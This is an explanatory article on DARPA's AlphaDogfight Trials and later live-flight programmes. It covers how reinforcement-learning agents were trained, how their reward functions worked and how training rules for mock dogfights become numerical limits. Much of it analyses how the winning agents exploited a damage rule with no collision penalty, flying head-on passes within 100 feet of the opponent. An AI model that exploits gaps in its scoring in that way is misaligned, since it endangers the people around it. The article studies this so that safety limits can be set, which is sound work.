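# Why AI dogfighting agents are restricted before they fly real aircraft, and how the limits are set

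## What is an AI dogfighting agent, and how does it learn to fight?

An AI dogfighting agent is software that flies a fighter aircraft in a dogfight, which is combat between aircraft within visual range of each other. It receives data about its own aircraft and the opponent's, and sends commands to the flight controls and throttle many times a second. Air forces still train for dogfights even though they have long-range missiles. According to Naval Air Training Command's *Basic Fighter Maneuvering Section Engaged Maneuvering* (2016), a manual for US Navy student pilots, crews in Vietnam often could not use such missiles, and jamming, rules of engagement or a moment's inattention could still bring two opposing aircraft within visual range.

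Much of the public evidence about these agents comes from one line of American programmes. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began Air Combat Evolution (ACE) in 2019. In its precursor, the AlphaDogfight Trials, eight teams entered agents to fly simulated F-16s. The agent from Heron Systems, a small company, won the final in August 2020 and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot. Shield AI (2021), a maker of autonomous flight software, announced its purchase of Heron in July 2021. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that agents from Shield AI, EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Johns Hopkins University flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, in December 2022. The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft, and it carries a safety pilot who can take over. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI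 in Aerospace* (2024) records that mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 began in 2023. DARPA (2026) announced that by July 2026 agents were also flying standard F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit.

### The geometry of a dogfight

A few quantities describe the state of a fight between two aircraft. Range is the distance between them, and closure rate is how fast that distance shrinks. The nose angle is the angle between the direction an aircraft points and the line to its opponent, so it is zero when the aircraft points straight at the opponent. The tail angle describes where an aircraft sits around its opponent, from zero directly behind the opponent's tail to 180 degrees directly in front of its nose. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, call the nose and tail angles the track angle and the adverse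 angle. They built Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second in the trials.

The classical aim is to bring both angles close to zero, which puts the attacker behind the opponent and pointing at it. Pilots usually approach that position through the control zone, a region behind the opponent from which the attacker can answer any defensive move. Air Education and Training Command's *T-38C Employment Fundamentals/Introduction to Fighter Fundamentals (IFF)* (2024), the US Air Force manual for new fighter pilots, places this zone 2,500 to 4,500 feet behind the other aircraft and 25 to 45 degrees off its tail. In the manual, the pilot waits there for the right range, angle and closing speed before moving in to shoot.

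Fighters that begin on equal terms often meet nose to nose, and the moment they pass at close range is called the merge. If each then turns towards the other, they fly two separate circles, and the aircraft that can turn through more degrees per second gains the advantage. If one turns left and the other right, they share one circle, and the aircraft with the tighter turn gains the advantage. Hard turns use up energy, in the form of speed or height, so a pilot has to choose when to make them. In its manual, Air Education and Training Command expects a two-circle fight between its T-38 trainers to take from 500 to over 1,000 degrees of turning before one pilot settles in behind the other. At the manual's example turn rate, that takes roughly 40 to 80 seconds.

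In the AlphaDogfight Trials, an agent's gun could hit only inside the weapons engagement zone, a cone 2 degrees wide that ran from 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of the aircraft. The zone was about 17 feet across at its near end and 105 feet at its far end. The simulator did not model bullets. An opponent held inside the zone lost "health", and lost it faster at shorter range. The damage depended only on range and nose angle, not on tail angle, so an opponent flying straight at the shooter was as valid a target as one flying away.

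Closure rate determines how long a shot lasts. Two aircraft flying head-on, both at 400 miles an hour, close at about 1,170 feet per second. They cross the depth of that zone in about two seconds, and if neither turns, they collide less than half a second later. A pursuer flying 50 miles an hour faster than the aircraft ahead takes about 34 seconds to cover the same depth.

The hard deck is an altitude that stands in for the ground. In the trials it was 1,000 feet, and an aircraft that went below it lost the fight.

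### How trial and error produces a policy

*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes reinforcement learning as an agent learning what to do without explicit instruction. The process is a loop. Lockheed Martin's agent is a convenient example of it because its builders published the details.

The agent receives an observation fifty times per simulated second. This is a list of numbers that includes the position, velocity and attitude of both aircraft, and details of the agent's own aircraft such as fuel and thrust. The policy, here a neural network, turns those numbers into an action, which sets the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. The simulator then calculates where both aircraft will be a fiftieth of a second later and returns a reward, a number that the reward function computes from the new situation. An engagement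 that reaches the 300-second limit has 15,000 of these steps.

Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. Pope and colleagues set it to 0.99. At fifty steps a second, a reward one second away then counts for about 60 percent of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for about 8 percent. A pay-off at the end of a long positional fight barely registers unless smaller rewards arrive along the way.

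The update uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given situation. The training program stores each step and later compares the critic's estimate for it with the reward received plus the critic's discounted estimate for the resulting situation. It uses the difference to correct the critic, then shifts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. Lockheed Martin's method also adds a small bonus for randomness, because a policy that settles on one tactic too early never discovers a better one. The policies that flew the aircraft took up to a month to train.

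The agent uses a manoeuvre more often when reward tends to follow it, and nothing in this loop refers to aggression or caution. The designers influence the agent's behaviour through what they score, what they simulate and which opponents they supply.

### The Coliseum

The opponents came largely from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulation for the trials. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes APL's training arena, the Coliseum. The simplest APL opponents flew straight and level or made small changes of height and speed on a timer. A scripted opponent detected the state of the fight and gave a prepared response, such as braking sharply when an attacker closed from behind. The strongest learned by self-play, in which an agent trains against earlier versions of itself.

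In the Coliseum, self-play starts with a store of frozen agents. The newest agent fights them, and the program periodically measures its win ratio. Once the ratio reaches a set level, the program copies the agent into the store as a new version and repeats the process, so the agent always faces a pool whose best member is a recent copy of itself. The program rates every stored agent by Elo, a system devised for chess that estimates relative skill from results, and draws opponents at random, favoring stronger ones. The mixture matters because an agent that trains against a single rival can learn tricks that fail against others.

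Lockheed Martin's team did something similar, using self-play and thirty other opponents, some of which imitated rival teams' agents. The team selected opponents more often if they were hard for its agent to beat, but capped any one opponent's share at 11.7 percent.

Self-play is good at exposing tactics that lose, but it won't flag a winning tactic that would endanger a pilot unless the scoring penalizes that danger. This is because all the saved versions of the agent learned from the same scoring in the same simulator.

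In the trials, the simulator rewarded an agent only for damaging its opponent. An untrained agent moves the controls more or less at random, so it may never point at another aircraft long enough to do any damage. Engineers call such a reward sparse. One remedy is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for progress that experts recognise as useful. Lockheed Martin's team, for instance, rewarded its agent for pointing towards the opponent and closing in from behind, and penalised it for flying too low. Another remedy is curriculum learning, in which the agent starts with an easier task and moves towards the real one in stages. The Coliseum advanced the curriculum by one stage whenever the agent reached the required win ratio.

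DeMay and colleagues caution that shaped rewards often encourage behaviour the designer did not intend, and that they restrict what the agent can discover because the designer has already specified part of the solution. They argue that a well-made curriculum can remove the need for shaping. Pope and colleagues used both, and defend shaping because the flight simulation was slow to compute and they wanted the agent to learn as much as possible from each simulated fight. Neither team published a controlled comparison, but Lockheed Martin's second place shows that shaping did not prevent strong performance. Both arguments matter for setting limits, because designers can use extra rewards to teach restraint as well as pursuit, with the same risk of unintended results.

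### What the simulator supplied and what it left out

APL based the simulation on JSBSim, an open-source program that computes how an aircraft responds to its controls, and used an F-16 model that moves and rotates freely in three dimensions. Pope and colleagues regard the simulation as more faithful than those in most earlier research of this kind, many of which let the agent choose from a set of ready-made manoeuvres.

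The agent received the opponent's exact position, velocity and attitude at every step, with no sensor noise, which is better information than any real cockpit could provide. DeMay and colleagues list "perfect state information" among the unrealistic features of the contest. Human pilots spend much of a fight trying to keep the other aircraft in view. Air Education and Training Command teaches the rule "lose sight, lose the fight", and warns that a small jet seen head-on can vanish within seconds. APL tried to reduce the agent's advantage by giving the human pilot in the final a virtual-reality display intended to match the agent's information, but the pilot still had to read the display. Agents have since worked with real sensors. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that in April 2026 they flew the X-62A through 27 intercepts using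 data from an infrared pod.

The simulation also seems to have left out the pilot's body and the wreckage of destroyed aircraft. This is inferred from Pope and colleagues, who mention neither when listing the agent's observations, its actions and the ways a fight could end. Both would matter a great deal in a real cockpit. Hard turns push blood away from the pilot's head, and if a pilot blacks out, Naval Air Training Command's rules stop the fight and send the aircraft home. A fighter that destroys an oncoming aircraft at 500 feet has under half a second before it reaches the debris.

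Small differences in computer hardware can also change the result of a fight. Lockheed Martin's team found that the same network's outputs differed by about one part in a million between graphics processors. The network made fifty decisions a second, and the differences compounded until some wins became losses. The team easily fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places during training, but the problem shows how closely a trained policy can depend on the conditions in which it learned.

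### Winning, flying safely and fighting a war

An agent won the simulated task if its opponent's health reached zero within 300 seconds, through gun damage or a breach of the hard deck. This was a clear test of skill, but only in fights between two aircraft with one gun each. Johns Hopkins APL soon expanded the simulation for ACE, and in 2021 it described fights of two aircraft against one, with missiles and "safety considerations" added.

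Success is measured differently in a mock fight between real aircraft. The shots are simulated, but the aircraft can still collide, so both have to return safely whoever wins. Navy students must keep 500 feet from every other aircraft, and the fight stops if anyone breaks a training rule. Agents now fly mock fights in real aircraft "routinely", according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. A policy that scored well in the trials could fail in the first few seconds of such a fight by doing something its training never penalized.

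In war, the opponent's weapons are live, and the distance that protects a student may help an enemy. Naval Air Training Command notes that a pilot who follows its 500-foot rule in a head-on pass may fly straight into the weapons envelope of an adversary who can shoot forwards. But an agent that ignores the rule is not necessarily ready for combat. The agents in the trials learned to beat a single opponent whose position they always knew exactly, while a wartime enemy may bring missiles, jamming and a wingman.

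## Why did the agents that won in simulation fly so dangerously?

### The August 2020 finals

The last event of the AlphaDogfight Trials ran from 18 to 20 August 2020. The eight agents fought APL's opponents on the first day and each other on the second, and the best four met in a knockout tournament on the third. DeMay and colleagues report that Heron Systems' agent, Falco, beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 in its semi-final and Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. Falco made 213 kills for 16 losses against other software, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom.

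Falco then won all five of its fights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. He was an Air National Guard pilot with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and a recent graduate of the Air Force Weapons School's instructor course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a US Navy squadron commander counted 15 valid gun attacks by Falco and none by Banger.

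The agent won most of its fights by turning straight towards its opponent at the start, firing as the two closed, and pulling away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, the Center for Public Integrity reported. In a live mock dogfight, such a pass would break both the 500-foot separation rule and the limit on gun angles, but the simulation enforced neither. Colonel Dan Javorsek, the DARPA programme manager, said in Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* that both aircraft, including the one flown by a trained pilot, "were violating routinely".

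Banger lasted longest in the fifth fight, when he turned hard away from the early head-on passes and dragged the fight down towards the hard deck. Aviation Week quotes Ben Bell, Heron's lead developer, as saying that the company's agents had earlier flown into the deck in almost half of their defensive situations, so the plan was sensible. This time the agent stayed above the deck, got behind Banger and shot him down in a fairly conventional way.

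The agent had the advantage of perfect information, while Banger had to follow his opponent by eye through a virtual-reality headset. The organisers helped him with an icon that pointed to an opponent out of view and a red flash whenever the agent's gun was on him. Banger had advantages too. He could change his tactics between fights, while the rules did not let the agents learn during the event. He also felt none of the force of his 9 g turns, and Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* points out that they would have put a heavy strain on him in a real cockpit. The agent's simulated F-16 kept to the physical limits of the real one, so the agent did not win by turning harder than a real F-16 can.

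Javorsek also warned that the score did not rule out the agent "latching onto some weird digital artefact" that nobody had considered. In the same remarks, reported by the technology news site Verdict, he said he had seen "some peculiar behaviours" in the fights. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) quotes a shorter version of the warning: "Modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed." Whether he was right depends on what the simulator rewarded.

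### What a head-on pass was worth

Most of the dangerous flying follows from one formula. Pope and colleagues give the damage per second to an opponent inside the weapons engagement zone as

D(d) = (3000 − d) / 2500, for 500 ≤ d ≤ 3000

where d is the range in feet. The damage rate is zero at 3,000 feet and climbs steadily to one unit per second at 500 feet. Any closer, and the gun does nothing. The paper does not state how much health an aircraft starts with, but the scale of the formula suggests one unit, and the calculations here assume it.

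Suppose an agent keeps its nose on an oncoming opponent for the whole pass, and the range shrinks at a constant closure rate of v feet per second. The aircraft then spend 1/v seconds on each foot of range, so the total damage is

(1/v) × ∫ (3000 − d)/2500 dd, from d = 500 to d = 3000

The integral is 2500²/(2 × 2500), or 1,250, so a clean pass removes 1250/v of the opponent's health. At 1,250 feet per second or less, one clean pass is enough to kill the opponent.

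| Speed of each aircraft | Closure rate | Damage, firing down to 500 feet | Damage, breaking off at 800 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mph | 1,173 ft/s | 1.07 (a kill) | 0.83 |
| 426 mph | 1,250 ft/s | 1.00 (a kill) | 0.77 |
| 500 mph | 1,467 ft/s | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 600 mph | 1,760 ft/s | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Each pass through the zone takes about two seconds. Even at 600 mph, where one pass is not enough, a second one is. A pilot who instead tries to settle in behind the opponent may need 40 to 80 seconds of hard turning, and a good opponent may never allow it.

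Three quarters of the damage comes from the nearer half of the zone. The last 300 feet, from 800 down to 500, make up 12 percent of the zone's depth but account for 23 percent of the damage, so an agent that breaks off early gives up the most damaging part of the attack. If both aircraft fly head-on at 400 mph and the agent aims perfectly from 3,000 feet inwards, the opponent's health runs out at a range of about 580 feet, half a second before the two would collide.

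The near-misses follow from the same arithmetic. When both aircraft fly at 500 mph, a full pass leaves the opponent with 15 percent of its health, so the fight goes on and the aircraft have to get past each other. An agent that holds its aim down to 500 feet has about a third of a second before the aircraft meet. In that time, even a 9 g turn moves it only about 17 feet sideways, or about 34 feet of separation if both aircraft swerve in opposite directions. An agent that uses the whole zone should therefore be expected to pass within 100 feet of its opponent.

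If the agent had kept a safe distance as it passed its opponent, it would have given up nearly all the damage it could do on the approach. To miss by 500 feet an opponent that holds its course, an aircraft flying at 500 mph has to begin a 9 g turn about 2,750 feet away. By then it has done about 1 percent of the damage needed for a kill, compared with 85 percent for an agent that keeps coming. If both aircraft turn away, they can wait until they are about 2,000 feet apart, and the figure rises to about 14 percent. These calculations are idealised and assume that turns reach full force at once, but the gap is too wide for the details to matter much.

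People who watched the finals compared the agent's flying to a game of chicken, in which the worst outcome is a crash because neither driver swerves. Pope and colleagues list the ways a simulated fight could end, and a collision is not among them, so an agent that didn't swerve risked only being shot by the other aircraft.

That risk was real, because in a head-on pass both aircraft are at the same range and do damage at the same rate. The winner is the one that keeps its nose within one degree of the target for more of the pass. If two aircraft meet at 400 mph, one that is on target for 95 percent of the available damage inflicts 1.01 units and gets the kill, while one that is on target for 85 percent inflicts 0.91 and loses. According to Aviation Week, Bell said that in the fights with Lockheed Martin's agent both aircraft were nose-on and doing damage, and Heron gained in the fractions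 of a second when the other agent's aim slipped. Pope and colleagues, on the losing side, saw their agent usually die in the first exchange, leaving the winner with only a little health.

Heron's engineers attributed the better aim to smoother control. Their agent changed its commands about ten times a second, while most rivals seemed to change theirs fifty times. Bell said in a live YouTube Q&A, reported by Aviation Today, that the slower rate forced the agent to line up a path that would keep the opponent in the cone for the next three seconds. A commentator for DARPA called the result "superhuman aiming ability" (Breaking Defense, *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*, 2020).

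Human pilots have little reason to develop this skill. The Navy commander in The War Zone explains that training rules prohibit forward-quarter gunshots, so few aviators are in the habit of taking them, and that the shot would be unlikely to hit anyway. A pilot has about three seconds to judge range, plane of motion and lead (how far ahead of the target to aim) while trying to avoid a collision. The agent did not have to work out lead because the simulated gun was "essentially a laser beam", according to Pressman (2020) in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*.

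### Lockheed Martin's reward function

The damage formula shows that head-on attacks were advantageous, but explaining how an agent learned to make them requires the reward function used in training. Heron's reward function may not be public. Bell said on the day of the final that the team intended to publish details of its training later that year, and its engineers only outlined the reward in interviews. Lockheed Martin's team published its reward function in full.

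Their agent has three low-level policies and a policy selector, a separate network that chooses ten times a second which policy flies the aircraft. The control-zone policy pursues the classical aim of getting behind the opponent. The aggressive and conservative shooters specialize in hitting the opponent and avoiding being hit. The team gave each policy its own reward function, a sum of terms computed at every step.

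| What the term scores | Control-zone policy | Aggressive shooter | Conservative shooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and pointing | 0 to +1 behind the opponent, −1 in front of it | 0 to −1, for pointing away from the opponent | Same as aggressive shooter |
| Gun on the opponent | +3 | +2 at 2,900 feet, rising to +4 at 1,000 feet | +3 |
| Opponent's gun on the agent | −3 | −2 at 4,100 feet, growing to −4 at 400 feet | −3 |
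| Closer than about 800 feet, when behind the opponent | Down to −2 | Not scored | Not scored |
| Lower than about 1,300 feet | Down to −4 | Down to −4 | Down to −4 |

The control-zone policy has one more term, which rewards closing in from behind. The signs in the printed formulas for two of the terms, being hit and being too close, conflict with the team's descriptions. The table follows the descriptions because they fit the agents' behaviour.

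The most important difference is in the first row. The control-zone policy loses one point for every step it spends anywhere in front of the opponent, wherever its own nose is pointing, so a head-on attack is penalized at every step. The shooters have no such penalty. Their score depends on whether they point at the opponent, not on which side of it they are on. According to Pope and colleagues, these policies learn to attack from all sides, including head-on, because the reward ignores the opponent's aspect.

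The shooters' pointing term also requires unusual precision. The penalty is the nose angle, as a fraction of 180 degrees, raised to the power 4/9. For an error of one degree, this gives a penalty of about 0.10 points per step, whereas a plain proportional penalty would be a negligible 0.006. The reward therefore strongly favors removing the last degree of error, and one degree was the edge of the gun's cone.

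The team calls the weight on gun hits the "aggressiveness factor". For the aggressive shooter it is

β(d) = 2 × ((2900 − d)/1900 + 1), for 1000 ≤ d ≤ 2900

which gives 2 at 2,900 feet, 3 at 1,950 feet and 4 at 1,000 feet. Despite the name, it does not describe a temperament. It makes a close hit worth twice as much as a distant one, much as the simulator's own damage formula does, and what observers called aggression is what a policy does when close hits are worth more. The penalty for being hit doubles in a similar way. In a perfectly mutual head-on exchange at 2,000 feet, the aggressive shooter gains about 2.9 points per step and loses about 3.1. Such an exchange is close to break-even, and slightly better aim makes it profitable.

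Of the three policies, only the control-zone policy had a term that penalised closeness, and that term applied only when the agent was behind its opponent. It was meant to stop the agent from overshooting, which means flying past the opponent and giving it the advantage. A head-on pass at 50 feet would not have triggered the penalty.

Even so, Lockheed Martin's agent was less reckless than Heron's. In the final it tended to stop attacking inside about 800 feet and turn for a better position, while Heron's kept attacking. Pope and colleagues suspect this was because they had multiplied the aircraft's health by ten to make practice fights last longer, which may have taught the agent to value its future position over immediate damage. Their reward formula is another reason. For all the policies, the reward for a gun hit fades at short range, falling to half at 1,000 feet and to about 2 percent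 at 800 feet, where the simulator's damage rate is still 88 percent of its maximum. The penalty for being hit stays close to full strength until about 400 feet, so inside 800 feet the agent had almost nothing to gain from a head-on exchange and a good deal to lose. The resulting behavior looked like caution, but it contributed to the agent's loss to Heron in the final.

The selector's reward did not favour attacking from behind either, although its first six versions had penalised the agent for any position away from the opponent's tail. In the seventh version, the team replaced that penalty with one for poor pointing, which brought the reward closer to the simulator's scoring. Across 300 test fights against three opponents, wins minus losses rose from 95 for version six to 111 for version seven, and reached 134 for the version that the team sent to the final. The team also added a third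 low-level policy in version seven, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

Discounting future rewards had the same effect. For the low-level policies, a reward 40 seconds away counted for about two billionths of an immediate one. The selector made ten decisions a second instead of fifty, so the same reward kept about 2 percent of its value. Training therefore did little to teach either network to pass up a shot for a better one several turns later.

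The agent won its match against a graduate of the Weapons School instructor course 5–0. According to Pope and colleagues, it took aggressive shots head-on and from the side, and exploited the pilot's positional mistakes.

### How Heron's agent came to the same tactic

Heron's reward was simpler, judging by its vice president Brett Darcey's description in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020). It was based on the target's distance and the angle between the agent's nose and the target, with "some other things built off of that". If his summary is right, the reward resembled that of Lockheed Martin's shooters. It favoured pointing at the opponent and being near it, and an agent flying head-on at its opponent does both.

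Darcey was firm that nobody had programmed the head-on shot. In his account, it emerged from the training league, in which agents fought each other for about five weeks. Bell said the league had 102 agents, with different reward structures, control schemes and network designs. The submitted agent had the equivalent of 31 years of flight time. As the agents all became good at ordinary manoeuvring, it became hard for any of them to get a steady shot from behind, and more and more fights ended in draws. Some agents then began to open with a head-on shot, and won. Heron kept the agents that won most often, which were the ones using this tactic.

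This explanation is plausible and fits the arithmetic. Equal opponents often draw in a turning fight because neither can gain the last few degrees. A head-on pass breaks the deadlock because small differences in aim decide it within two seconds. However, the explanation was given afterwards by the winning company's vice president, who introduced it with "what we think happened", and no published data show the tactic spreading through the league.

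Once some agents attack head-on, the others come under pressure to do the same, because an agent that turns away gives up its shot before the attacker does. Pressman reports that when the agent flew straight at Banger in the match, he tried to duck out of the way and it twisted round behind him. The agent's conventional flying also put opponents at risk if they declined the head-on merge. Darcey said that when the fight became a two-circle turn instead, his agent could still get behind them and shoot.

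### The 51 percent remark

Bell told Sandboxx News that Heron's agent placed equal weight on damaging its opponent and on limiting its own risk, and that if it "sees a 51% chance of scoring a kill" on the way into a neutral merge, it takes that chance. Bell's remark describes how the agent behaves after training, and the agent may never compute such a probability.

The remark is exactly right for equal weights. Let a kill earn one point, let a loss cost L points, and let p be the chance that the attack succeeds. If every attack ends in one or the other, the expected gain is

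p − L(1 − p)

which is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L). For L = 1 the threshold is 50 percent, so a 51 percent chance is worth taking. For L = 9 it is 90 percent. For L = 99, which may still be low for an aircraft with a person in it, it is 99 percent.

This threshold assumes that declining the attack is worth nothing. If the agent can decline the pass and fight on with an expected score of w, the threshold rises to (L + w)/(1 + L). With L = 1 and w = 0.5, the agent should attack only if its chance of success is at least 75 percent. When ordinary manoeuvring between good agents produces mostly draws, w is close to zero and the threshold falls back towards 50 percent. Gambling at the merge therefore made more sense as the opponents in Heron's league got better at defending themselves.

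The calculation changes again if a successful attack can also destroy the attacker, through a collision or by flying into the wreckage. Let c be the chance of that after a kill. The attack is then worth making only if p is greater than L/(1 + L(1 − c)). If c is 10 percent, the threshold rises from 50 to 53 percent when L = 1, and from 90 to 99 percent when L = 9. When L = 9 and c is more than one in nine, no accuracy is high enough to justify the attack. The simulation apparently set c to zero, so the agents could not learn to account for this risk.

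Bell also said that Heron could adjust the agent to give its own safety more weight, which might make pilots more comfortable with it. In these terms, Heron would raise L, which would reduce only the dangers that the simulator counts. A larger penalty for being shot would make the agent more selective about which head-on passes to accept. But it would not discourage a pass at 50 feet against an opponent with poor aim, because such a pass never ends in a recorded loss. To discourage those passes, the designers would have to penalize closeness itself.

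Published reward functions for air combat use quite different values of L. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) scores victory at +1,000 and defeat at −1,000, so the terminal reward has the same even odds as Heron's agent, though other terms add a penalty for an incoming missile. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deliberately sets some penalties above the reward for a kill, so that an agent that shoots down two opponents and then hits the arena boundary should end with a net loss. Other designs change what a kill is worth. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward for a kill grows the more the agent attacks from behind. In *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch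 Missions* (2024), the agent receives no reward for bringing an opponent down by ramming.

### Correct play, a poor objective or a flaw in the simulator

The head-on attacks have three possible explanations, each with a different remedy. If the agents were playing the stated task correctly, they need no repair, only care about where they are flown. If the objective was badly specified, the scoring needs to change. If the agents were exploiting a flaw in the simulator, the simulator needs to be improved.

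There is good evidence that the agents were playing correctly under the simulation's rules. The damage formula makes a head-on pass the fastest way to win, so the agent with the better aim should choose one. Heron's and Lockheed Martin's agents both attacked head-on, although they were trained with different learning algorithms and rewards. This makes it less likely that the tactic was an accident of one company's training. The two cases are not independent, however, because both teams trained in the same simulator and Lockheed Martin practised against imitations of rival agents. Heron's agent also had other ways to win, and used them when opponents refused the pass. Banger had been trained to keep 500 feet from other aircraft, but by Javorsek's account he too routinely broke that limit in a simulation that did not enforce it.

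In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek defined the goal of the trials as earning the respect of fighter pilots by showing that an agent could learn basic fighter manoeuvres and use them in a simulated dogfight. A simple score was an adequate objective for that and hard to argue with, but it left out most of what matters for an agent that would share airspace with people. DARPA was already planning to move to real aircraft, so the gap was foreseeable.

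Comparing the hard deck with aircraft separation is close to a natural experiment on this point, because flying below the deck lost the fight, while flying within 100 feet of another aircraft carried no penalty. Heron's agents initially hit the deck in almost half of their defensive situations. The company aimed for zero deck strikes in the final event, and its agent made none against Banger, who was trying to provoke one. No team had a comparable reason to work on separation, and separation did not improve. The agents learned to avoid the ground and, to a degree, the opponent's gun, both of which could lose them a fight, but they had no experience of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity's explanation for the near-collisions, that the system had no instinct of self-preservation, is therefore true but incomplete.

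Javorsek's suspicion of a digital artefact is harder to assess because it covers two different things. One is a bug, an unknown error in the flight model or the damage calculation, but no published account of the trials identifies one. Lockheed Martin's trouble with rounding differences shows that small numerical effects could change who won a fight, but nobody has connected them with Heron's tactics. The head-on attacks can be explained without a bug, because they follow from a damage rule that APL wrote on purpose.

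He had a better case for the other possibility, that the agent's advantage rested on known simplifications. The simulated gun used a cone instead of bullets, which Aviation Week reports spared the teams from having to train an agent when to pull the trigger. Real rounds take time to arrive, so the shooter has to aim ahead of a target that can move in the meantime. The agent's perfect information about its opponent's position mattered at least as much. One degree spans about 52 feet at a range of 3,000 feet but about 9 feet at 500 feet, so a sensor that misplaced the opponent by ten feet could spoil the most valuable part of the attack.

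It is unclear how much of the advantage would survive in a more faithful simulator. Rerunning the same matches with modelled bullets and noisy position data would test whether the head-on attack still wins, but no published account of the trials describes such a rerun. Professionals at the time tended to think the skill was partly real. The Navy commander in The War Zone doubted that a human could make the shot reliably, but he was confident that an agent with the same data could take a valid missile shot faster than he could.

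A better gun model would not be enough to make the agents safe in live flight. It could make head-on attacks less rewarding, and agents would then make fewer of them, but it would not penalize passing close to another aircraft. An agent with another reason to fly at its opponent's nose, such as a missile shot or a quicker route to the opponent's tail, would come just as near.

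## Which rules bind mock dogfights between real aircraft, and how do they become numerical limits?

Air forces restricted close passes long before software flew fighters. Pilots call these restrictions training rules, and most of them govern the approach itself, whatever weapon the pilot is simulating. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), or Air Force Manual 11-214, defines training rules as peacetime rules whose violation endangers flight safety, and distinguishes them from rules of engagement, which govern fighting a real enemy. The 2022 edition still appears to be in force, because the service's *F-16—Operations Procedures* (April 2026) refers pilots to it for air combat.

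The US Navy puts its training rules in student manuals and squadron briefing guides. In Regulatory Article 2327, *Air Combat Manoeuvring, Basic Fighter Manoeuvres and Basic Helicopter Manoeuvres*, the UK's Military Aviation Authority expects the people responsible for each flying organisation to set a minimum height, a minimum separation and manoeuvring limits for their own aircraft. The article itself gives no distances or heights.

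All these documents address people. Before an agent can follow the rules, engineers have to turn them into quantities that a computer can check.

### Separation, gun range and the merge

Both American services set the separation bubble at 500 feet. The U.S. Air Force measures it as slant range, the straight-line distance between two aircraft in any direction. The Air Force doubles the minimum to 1,000 feet at night, in bad weather, around bombers and tankers, and for students in its formal training units. In one kind of night exercise, flown with night-vision goggles, the minimum is 1,500 feet.

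According to a U.S. Navy training manual, the reason for the 500 feet is that pilots often find it difficult to perceive how fast another aircraft is closing. Nearly all of an oncoming aircraft's visible growth comes just before the two meet. An F-16's wings span about 33 feet, so an oncoming F-16 covers 0.2 of a degree of the pilot's view at 9,000 feet and still only 0.6 of a degree at 3,000. If both aircraft fly at 500 miles an hour, they cover those last 3,000 feet in two seconds.

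The minimum range for gun attacks is longer than the 500-foot bubble. The U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering*, a manual for the T-45C trainer, sets it at 1,000 feet. The October 2023 *NATOPS Briefing Guide* from VT-6, a Navy training squadron, says pilots break off every gun attack at 1,000 feet "to ensure a 500 foot pass". The extra 500 feet give pilots room to see the problem and turn away. A pursuer closing at 50 miles an hour covers that distance in almost seven seconds. At 200 miles an hour it takes 1.7 seconds, and in a head-on pass with both aircraft at 500 miles an hour it takes a third of a second.

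No pilot can react in a third of a second, so head-on attacks need a separate rule. The T-45C manual prohibits them. Another U.S. Navy training manual prohibits gun attacks within 45 degrees of the opponent's nose, to avoid mid-air collisions. The U.S. Air Force defines the same cone by measuring the angle from the opponent's tail, and its pilots must stop any gun attack above 135 degrees once the range is inside 9,000 feet.

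The Air Force also stops head-on missile attacks at 9,000 feet if the attacker's nose points straight at the opponent, and instructs the pilot to turn hard enough to preserve the minimum range. Guns and missiles have little in common at that distance, so using the same limit for both suggests that the rule is meant to prevent collisions.

The Air Force does not explain why it chose 9,000 feet, but the figure is easy to justify. If two aircraft meet head-on at 500 miles an hour each and one holds its course, the other has to start a moderate 3 g turn about 4,700 feet away to miss it by 500 feet. Breaking off at 9,000 feet leaves the pilot roughly three seconds to notice the danger and begin the turn.

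The whole gun zone in the AlphaDogfight Trials lay inside that limit, so every head-on shot in the trials would have broken the Air Force's rule. The Navy's minimum range would have reduced the damage from other attacks too. Under the trials' damage formula, an attacker closing at a steady rate does 36 percent of its damage between 1,000 and 500 feet.

Pilots also need to know which way to go at the merge. Under the U.S. Navy rule, each aircraft keeps to the side it is already tending towards. If there is no such trend, each gives way to the right, so that they pass left side to left side, and the pilots announce their intentions by radio. Under the U.S. Air Force rule, each aircraft clears to the right unless that would make their paths cross, and the one with its nose higher tries to go above the other if it has the energy. These conventions protect the pilots only if both aircraft follow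 them.

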